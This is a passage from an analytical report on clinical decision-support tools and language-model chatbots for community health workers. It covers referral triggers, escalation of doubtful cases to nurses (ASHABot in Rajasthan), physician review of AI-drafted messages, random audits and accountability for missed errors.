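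The Congolese figures also give a rough rate of unnecessary referrals. Among children without a danger sign, workers made the wrong referral decision for 5 of 60 in ordinary practice and 3 of 55 with the tool. If all of these were unnecessary referrals, the rates were 8.3% and 5.5%, close to the assumed 5%.

A trigger acts between recognising a sign and referring the child. In the Ugandan registers, workers referred 177 of the 229 children with a recorded danger sign (77%), but only 6 of the 15 whose sole complaint was a cough or fast breathing. Matte and colleagues suggest that workers may have seen no chest indrawing in some of these children and given them an antibiotic instead, or may have forgotten to tick the referral box.

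Workers seem to follow treatment rules more reliably than referral rules. An earlier study in the same part of Uganda, *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda*, found that village health workers gave the recommended treatment to 94% to 97% of children with malaria, pneumonia or diarrhoea, but appropriately referred only 44% of children with a negative malaria test.

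#### How many families complete the journey

*Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* followed thousands of children with suspected severe malaria in three countries. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 65.0% completed referral, compared with 57.3% in Uganda and 41.3% in Nigeria. The review of earlier malaria programmes found a median of 67.1% across six studies.

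A well-supported programme can do better. In *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals*, Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues (2018) found that 102 of 136 caregivers in rural Uganda (75%) took the child to the local health centre after a community health worker referred them, and 121 (89%) went there or somewhere else. *Pre-referral Rectal Artesunate Treatment by Community-Based Treatment Providers* mentions an earlier trial in which 90% to 99% of referrals were completed.

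The next table repeats the calculation with these figures, still assuming that 30 in every 1,000 children are severely ill. The results are approximate because the calculation combines data from different places and treats a child with a danger sign as severely ill.

| Inputs | Severely ill children referred | Other children referred | Severely ill children who arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 24 | 48 | 14 |
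| Congolese workers, ordinary practice; 65% complete referral | 15 | 81 | 10 |
| Congolese workers with tool and training; 65% complete referral | 26 | 53 | 17 |
| Same workers; Nigerian completion rate of 41.3% | 26 | 53 | 11 |
| Same workers; completion rate of 90% | 26 | 53 | 23 |

The calculation also gives a rough idea of how much the trigger itself contributes. In the invented example, if workers referred only 77% of the severely ill children in whom they recognised a sign, as in the Ugandan registers, about 11 of the 30 would arrive. Mandatory referral would raise this to 14, and increasing the share of families who complete the journey from 60% to 90% would then add seven more. A programme that paid for the software but not for transport could therefore miss most of the possible benefit.

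### Signs that nobody looks for

A worker can fill in a required answer about chest indrawing without lifting the child's shirt to look. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, observers watched clinicians at primary care facilities in Tanzania examine sick children. Clinicians with a digital tool based on fixed rules still missed more than half of 14 major symptoms and signs on average, assessing 46.4% of them compared with 26.3% without the tool. Of the individual checks, only those for weight, height and pallor were significantly more common with the tool.

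Nigerian medicine vendors seem to have had a similar problem. According to *Assessment of integrated community case management of childhood illness (ICCM) practices*, the share of 165 vendors who referred a child with a danger sign rose from 55.8% to 94.5% between two quarters, but the share who checked for danger signs rose only from 57% to 61%. Vendors may find it easier to learn what to do about a danger sign than to get into the habit of checking for one.

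The Congolese results suggest that a simpler tool combined with training can improve checking. A form could also ask for an observation that is harder to invent than a yes or no, such as the number of breaths in a minute or what the child did when the worker offered a drink. But each extra question takes time, and a worker who has to answer 15 before she can ask about a rash may stop using the tool.

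Mandatory referral may also give workers a reason to record fewer danger signs. A worker who knows that a "yes" will lead to an argument with the family about a long journey might answer "no". None of these studies measured this. Supervisors could look for workers who never record a danger sign, but that would take a lot of data. At Malawi's rate of 1.4%, even a careful worker would have about a one in four chance of finding no danger sign in 100 feverish children.

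### More alarms without more referrals in Rwanda

A warning that the worker can dismiss may have little effect on referrals. In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) studied ePOCT+ in 32 Rwandan health centres where nurses see sick children. ePOCT+ contains no language model. It guides the nurse through questions and tests on a tablet, then uses fixed rules to propose diagnoses and treatments, which the nurse can accept or reject. Half of the centres used it from the start, and the others began after five months of routine care.

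The tool was mainly meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, and it seems to have done this very well. In visits where the nurse completed the electronic record, antibiotic prescriptions fell from 70.5% under routine care to between 24.5% and 28.3% with the tool.

Nurses identified a severe illness that called for referral in under 1% of visits with routine care and in 12% to 13% with ePOCT+. Yet in the centres that switched to the tool, they recommended referral in 2.8% of visits before the change and 2.6% after. In the other centres, the rate was 6.6% in the first five months and 5.2% in the next five. Even in those centres, nurses referred only about half as many children as had a severe diagnosis.

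Fewer than 15% of the children they did refer were in hospital within a week. This figure is not directly comparable with the 75% completion rate in Uganda, because it excludes children whom the hospital examined and sent home. At these rates, 1,000 visits with the tool would lead to 120 to 130 severe diagnoses and 26 to 66 referrals, but only about four to seven of the referred children would stay in hospital.

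The nurses may have been right to ignore many of the alarms. Most children recovered, and clinical failure, which mostly meant that a child had not improved by day seven, was about as common with the tool as without it. If referral had been mandatory, the centres that switched would have gone from referring about 28 children per 1,000 to more than 120. That might have saved a few children, but it could also have filled a district hospital with children who would have recovered at home. The study was too small to show which effect would have been larger.

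Health workers override fixed rules elsewhere too. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports that in Cambodia, 45.6% of patients for whom a tool did not recommend antibiotics got them anyway. Officers in Nairobi were also free to ignore the red alerts, even when the advice was sound. With a mandatory referral trigger, the worker cannot override the referral on the screen but still has to persuade the family to go.

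### What a referral asks of families and hospitals

In the invented example, two of every three referrals are unnecessary. If only 1.4% of children were severely ill, as the Malawian records suggest, about four in five would be unnecessary. For a family, an unnecessary referral can mean a day's lost wages, a fare and other children left with a neighbour. After several such journeys, a mother might reasonably refuse the next one, even if her child needed it.

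Jarolimova and colleagues asked 34 Ugandan caregivers why they had not gone to the local health centre. The most common reasons were that the child had improved, they had no time, it was easier to go elsewhere, or they had other children to look after. Some expected the centre to be closed or out of medicine. Of weekday referrals, 79% led to a visit to the centre, compared with 58% of weekend referrals. Software could show which facility is open and has staff that day, if someone kept the information up to date.

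Zambian programmes tried to make the referral journey easier. *Use of rectal artesunate for severe malaria at the community level, Zambia* (Green, Quigley and colleagues, 2019) describes a project in one district that trained community volunteers and provided a first dose of artesunate and bicycle ambulances. After positive results there, a larger project in ten districts helped communities set up emergency transport, food banks and savings schemes (Green, Quigley and colleagues, 2023, *Rectal artesunate for severe malaria, implementation research, Zambia*). A health ministry that makes referral mandatory should probably budget for this kind of help, since the rule creates the need to travel.

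Treating a child before the journey could lead parents to think that the child no longer needs a hospital. Some researchers proposed this explanation for the disappointing results with rectal artesunate in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda that led WHO to halt the drug's deployment. *WHO should accelerate, not stall, rectal artesunate deployment* argues that the study behind those results does not provide reliable evidence for this explanation, partly because workers may have given the drug to the sickest children. Whoever was right, a programme whose software contained the booklet's rule would have needed to review that rule promptly on every worker's phone.

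Reaching a health facility doesn't guarantee good care. In the three-country study, none of the Nigerian children received the recommended follow-up malaria tablets before they left the referral facility. Jarolimova and colleagues found no link between completing a referral and the child's recovery. They suggest that the health centre may have lacked staff or equipment, some referrals may have been unnecessary, or families may have stayed home when the child seemed less ill.

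A child can also look better on arrival at the referral facility than she did at home. *The five continuum of care criteria that should accompany rectal artesunate interventions* reports that in Malawi, some staff at referral facilities did not know how to manage a child whose danger signs had disappeared after the first dose. The software could help by recording the danger sign, the time and the drug in a note. Without that note, a nurse who sees the feverish girl sipping water two hours later may send her home.

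### When the rules are too rigid, or do not apply

The WHO list requires urgent referral both for a child who has coughed for 14 days and for one who is having convulsions. Both need to see someone, but a cheerful four-year-old with a lingering cough can usually wait until morning. A worker who has to make him travel at night may lose faith in the tool. Jha and colleagues' rules avoid some of this problem by separating crises from cases that need care the same day. More levels of urgency would make the rules less rigid but harder to learn and check.

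No list covers every serious illness, so a trigger should only add referrals. A green "no danger signs" message could give false reassurance, as other green lights can. If the feverish girl could still drink a few hours earlier, no rule on the list would have sent her to hospital then. When a child stays at home, the screen should therefore tell the worker what to ask the mother to watch for, and that the child must go to hospital at once if she gets worse or stops drinking.

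## Passing doubtful cases to a better-trained person

A ten-month-old who is drinking less than usual, but has not stopped, has no danger sign on the WHO list. Her community health worker can follow the chatbot's advice or escalate the case, which means passing it to a better-trained person for a decision. A nurse on the phone might ask how many wet nappies the girl has had that day and judge from the answer whether she needs to travel for care. Escalation only works if someone recognises that the case is doubtful and a better-trained person answers in time.

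### Who decides that a case is doubtful

If the worker decides when to ask for help, she will ask only when she has doubts. A worker who believes the chatbot's false reassurance has no reason to call anyone. The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. If they had phoned a nurse about every answer they rejected, and 50 of every 1,000 answers had been wrong, the nurse would have received roughly 20 calls about wrong answers and 142 about right ones. Even a nurse who never made a mistake could have corrected only those 20 wrong answers, and the other 30 would have reached patients. The calls about right answers could also have been useful, because the nurse could have confirmed good advice that the worker was about to drop.

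The model can also decide when to pass a question on, as ASHABot does when its document library has no answer. This reveals gaps in the library but not mistakes in the answers. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, uses AI to sort questions by urgency. According to WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), PROMPTS flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and sends them straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. The model doesn't reply to these messages, but it still has to recognise them as urgent.

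How users describe a problem can influence a model's decision. *SIM-UT* (2026), a paper on testing medical triage chatbots, describes patients who play down their symptoms because they are frightened, cannot afford care or do not want to lose a day's work. They add no new medical facts but may still get a less urgent rating. A health worker who dreads sending a poor family on a long journey might also play down a patient's symptoms.

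A programme could use a fixed rule to pass on cases whether or not anyone doubts the advice. For example, it could send a nurse every question about a newborn or about a drug that is not on the worker's card. The nurse would then see some errors that neither the worker nor the model had noticed, but would also see a lot of sound advice.

### ASHABot and the questions it could not answer

Ramjee and colleagues tested ASHABot with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan's Salumbar district for 107 days in 2024. When an ASHA types or records a question, the software searches a library of government guidelines and ASHA handbooks, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the library does not contain the answer, ASHABot replies that it has no answer and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives.

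Because nurse-midwives' own training is limited, ASHABot waits for at least three relevant replies from them, then combines the replies and sends the ASHA the result. If the replies conflict, it follows the majority, and if there is a tie, it sends the question to more nurse-midwives. Doctors on the research team approve any additions to the library based on these answers. The additions let ASHABot answer similar questions itself.

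The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, 555 of them from one woman. ASHABot classified 1,612 as clinical questions, answered 1,348 and replied "I don't know" to the other 264. It then sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 prompts asking for help, and they agreed to only 1,491. Each question got 2.28 replies on average, fewer than the three needed for a combined answer. Only 19 of the 264 questions got a combined answer.

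Those 19 answers took 58.6 hours on average to reach the ASHA. A few very late ones probably raised the average, since the standard deviation was 99 hours, but most ASHAs had already found the answer elsewhere. *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*, a later article from Microsoft, whose researchers helped build the tool, says the nurses' answers arrive "within hours". By then 869 ASHAs had joined, and the service may have become faster, but the article gives no measured times.

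The "I don't know" replies were useful even without a later answer, because the ASHA then knew to look elsewhere. For urgent questions, ASHAs turned to their handbooks, the internet, a nurse-midwife or a doctor. When ASHABot could not answer one ASHA's question about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup, she asked a community health officer, who told her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. When ASHAs knew part of the answer, they acted on that and sometimes asked ASHABot again later.

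An average wait of more than two days is too long for a sick baby. A worker who has found a danger sign should start the referral without waiting for a reply. In less urgent cases, she needs to know how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers. The safest instruction is probably to refer the patient, though this would cause many unnecessary journeys if supervisors are slow to reply.

#### The wrong answers that stayed with the ASHA

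ASHABot would not escalate an answer it had found in its library, even if the answer was wrong. Before the trial, field workers from Khushi Baby had tested it with 374 questions. It answered 299, and the workers marked nine of those answers as inaccurate. Three of the nine resulted from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses.

If ASHABot had made mistakes at the same rate in the trial, about 40 of its 1,348 answers would have been wrong. The true number may have been lower, because the researchers had corrected the errors they found. It may also have been higher, because two doctors who checked samples of 63 and 100 answers gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

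The ASHAs were the only check on these answers before they acted on them. In a training session of about 15 minutes, a field worker had told them that ASHABot could be wrong and to ask a nurse-midwife if unsure. Many first tested it with questions they could already answer. It did well, so they gradually checked less. Of the 18 ASHAs Ramjee and colleagues interviewed, 17 reported no inconsistencies in its answers. ASHAs also said they would be more inclined to believe ASHABot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry.

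The other ASHA did question ASHABot's advice, which was to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should be taken at night after food, and when she asked her nurse-midwife, the nurse-midwife agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues consider ASHABot's answer correct, so escalation replaced correct advice with incorrect advice. The problem may not be limited to nurse-midwives. In Rwanda, senior doctors rated language models' written answers above those of general practitioners and nurses, the people a community health worker would be likely to ask. But the clinicians in that comparison could not ask for missing facts, as a nurse or doctor on the phone can.

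ASHABot may also have reduced how many problems ASHAs took to their supervisors. One ASHA mixed up the vaccines for two babies on a chaotic day. She stopped worrying after she asked ASHABot and read that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. The ASHAs valued being able to ask without being scolded, but a supervisor who never hears about a vaccine mix-up cannot check on the babies or help prevent another mix-up.

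#### Why the nurse-midwives seldom replied

Many nurse-midwives saw ASHABot as unpaid extra work. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions and annoyed that experienced ASHAs were asking such basic ones. Others were afraid to show what they didn't know, and one said, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer." Most ignored questions they couldn't answer rather than say so, so ASHABot could not distinguish a nurse-midwife who was busy from one who had no answer.

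Some questions were impossible to answer safely. An ASHA might ask for the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for a mother or a newborn, and ASHABot gave the nurse-midwife no way to ask. The software also transcribed some voice messages incorrectly. It once turned "BCG" into "BCC", and a nurse-midwife ignored the question because she assumed it was about a vaccine she didn't know.

Accepting one reply instead of three would have given the ASHAs many more answers, since most questions probably got at least one. But individual nurse-midwives took 31 hours on average to reply, and a single reply is more likely to be wrong. Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting how many questions each nurse-midwife is sent per day, and letting ASHAs rephrase an unclear question before anyone else sees it. The nurse could also get missing facts by phone, as in the Kenyan service, but would have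 to be free to make the call.

### How much senior time escalation needs

Suppose a programme has 50 workers who each see 20 cases a day, and they escalate 10% of their 1,000 cases. If each review takes four minutes, the 100 reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes of senior staff time every day. The table shows how this changes with the escalation rate.

| Share of cases escalated | Reviews per day | Minutes of senior time | Full-time reviewers (8-hour day) |
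|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in the Kenyan service | 70 | 280 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 100 | 400 | 0.8 |
| 16%, about the share ASHABot could not answer | 160 | 640 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8.3 |

At 10%, one reviewer can handle the work if she has no patients of her own. Cases don't arrive evenly, though. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely around four minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 20 minutes before she opens a case. At 11%, the wait is about 44 minutes. At 12%, she has no spare time, so the backlog tends to keep growing. If the rate doubles to 20%, she can finish only 120 of the 200 cases, leaving 80 for the next day, when another 200 arrive.

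These figures are rough. The ASHAs in Salumbar visit about ten households a day, which would halve the work, but a reviewer who has to phone the worker or the family may need much longer than four minutes. The Kenyan service receives about 15,000 questions a day, so its nurses get about 1,050 urgent ones. At four minutes each, these would take 70 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of about nine nurses.

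Few places have that many senior staff to spare. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. If each of the 50 workers served 1,000 people, as an ASHA does, their area would have about 15 physicians for all its hospitals and clinics at the sub-Saharan rate. Reviewing 10% of cases would occupy nearly one of them, and reviewing 20% nearly two.

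Doubling the escalation rate may also catch few additional errors. If 5% of the advice is wrong and the programme picks the extra 100 cases at random, the reviewer would take 400 minutes to find about five errors. That time would be better spent on the cases where a mistake could do the most harm, such as those of young babies whom the model advises keeping at home.

### When a physician reviews every answer first

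A programme could avoid the problem of unnoticed errors by having a physician approve every answer before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), using g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text without giving them individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician, who remains responsible for the decision, later reads the note, the draft and the transcript, makes any changes, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

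Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Each review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saves substantial time in a clinic where a physician would otherwise see every patient. But community health workers mostly work without a physician, so reviewing their cases would require additional physician time.

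The reviewers did not clearly improve g-AMIE's work. They consistently corrected made-up details, which they could check against the transcript. But a separate panel of physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. The panel considered the reviewers' final decisions appropriate in just half of the cases, and usually objected to how they had edited the notes. Some of this may reflect different ideas of what a note is for, since some reviewers had patients in mind and others billing.

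Reviewers may also fail to notice a question that g-AMIE didn't ask. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each case. Even a good clinician would not ask about all of them, but the reviewer has to recognise when an omission matters.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Google system with real patients at a Boston clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults used it before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched each conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when a patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct the system about the date of an operation.

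This is encouraging, but finding no such cases in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. Live supervision also takes up a physician for the whole conversation. Supervision that takes less of a physician's time was not always reliable, even in this clinic. The clinicians who saw the patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of 60 surveys they reported that they had no chance to read either.

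Vedadi and colleagues describe a faster arrangement at Alan, a telehealth company, where a general practitioner must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. A review that quick would be far more useful to an ASHA than an answer two days later. But a programme with 1,000 cases a day would need more than eight full-time reviewers, even at four minutes per case.

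### Auditing a sample afterwards

Senior staff can also audit a share of cases after the patients have gone home. This is usually too late to help those patients, but the audit can include cases that nobody thought were doubtful. Vedadi and colleagues mention that some agreements between physicians and nurse practitioners require reviews of charts or prescriptions. No published field trial appears to have tested whether such audits reduce the errors that community health workers make when using a language model.

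If the programme with 1,000 daily cases audited 50 of them at random, the reviews would take 200 minutes a day. After 25 working days, it would have 1,250 reviews, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. It would probably notice if a new version of the model doubled the error rate. But it could easily miss rare, disastrous errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have about a 29% chance of not appearing in the month's sample. The programme would also have only about 25 reviewed cases per worker, too few to judge how well each worker checks the model's advice.

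A random audit could therefore run alongside a closer review of high-risk cases, such as babies who stayed at home. The auditors would need to phone some of the families, because a record cannot show a symptom that nobody asked about. Even reading the conversations takes a lot of work. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual health chatbot, describes continuous human review of the conversation logs as essential for safety but hard to sustain at scale.

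Audits may also discourage workers from asking questions. Some ASHAs avoided sensitive topics because they thought Khushi Baby might be watching. One wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that a leak would harm the woman's family. The researchers and Khushi Baby's staff did monitor the questions and answers, though they did not share them with the ASHAs' supervisors. Auditors could explain who reads the messages and remove names, but removing names would make it harder to contact a patient who had received dangerous advice.

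### Who is answerable for a missed error

Suppose a government document contains a wrong dose, and the doctors who prepare the chatbot's library miss it. The model repeats the dose and the ASHA passes it on. Her nurse-midwife never sees the question, because the chatbot found an answer. Everyone involved could reasonably say someone else should have caught the error. The ASHA may still get most of the blame, because she is the only one the family has met.

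Ramjee and colleagues ask who should be accountable for a chatbot's mistakes but do not answer the question. In Google's design, the physician is accountable because she sees each case and can refuse to approve the message. A nurse-midwife cannot fairly be held accountable in the same way for answers that were never sent to her for review. If she does receive a question, her supervisors have to give her time to answer it and let her admit when she doesn't know.

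Combining several replies makes responsibility harder to trace. ASHABot did not tell the ASHAs which nurse-midwives had answered, and a few nurse-midwives felt answering this way reduced their liability. Anonymity may encourage replies from people who fear judgement, but it also leaves the ASHA with nobody to call if the answer doesn't fit her patient.

One fair approach would be to hold people responsible for the errors they had the knowledge, information and time to catch. An ASHA could be responsible for ignoring a dose on her card, and a supervisor for a wrong reply to a clear question. The developer and the programme would be responsible for mistakes in the library and for dangerous questions that the software failed to escalate. The health service would be responsible if it promised a reply within an hour but employed too few people to give one.

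To apply this after a patient is harmed, investigators would need to know what the worker asked, what the model replied and who saw the exchange. That requires detailed records, and some ASHAs already fear that their employers will use such records against them. A programme would have to decide in advance who can open the records and whether a worker who reports her own mistake is protected from punishment.
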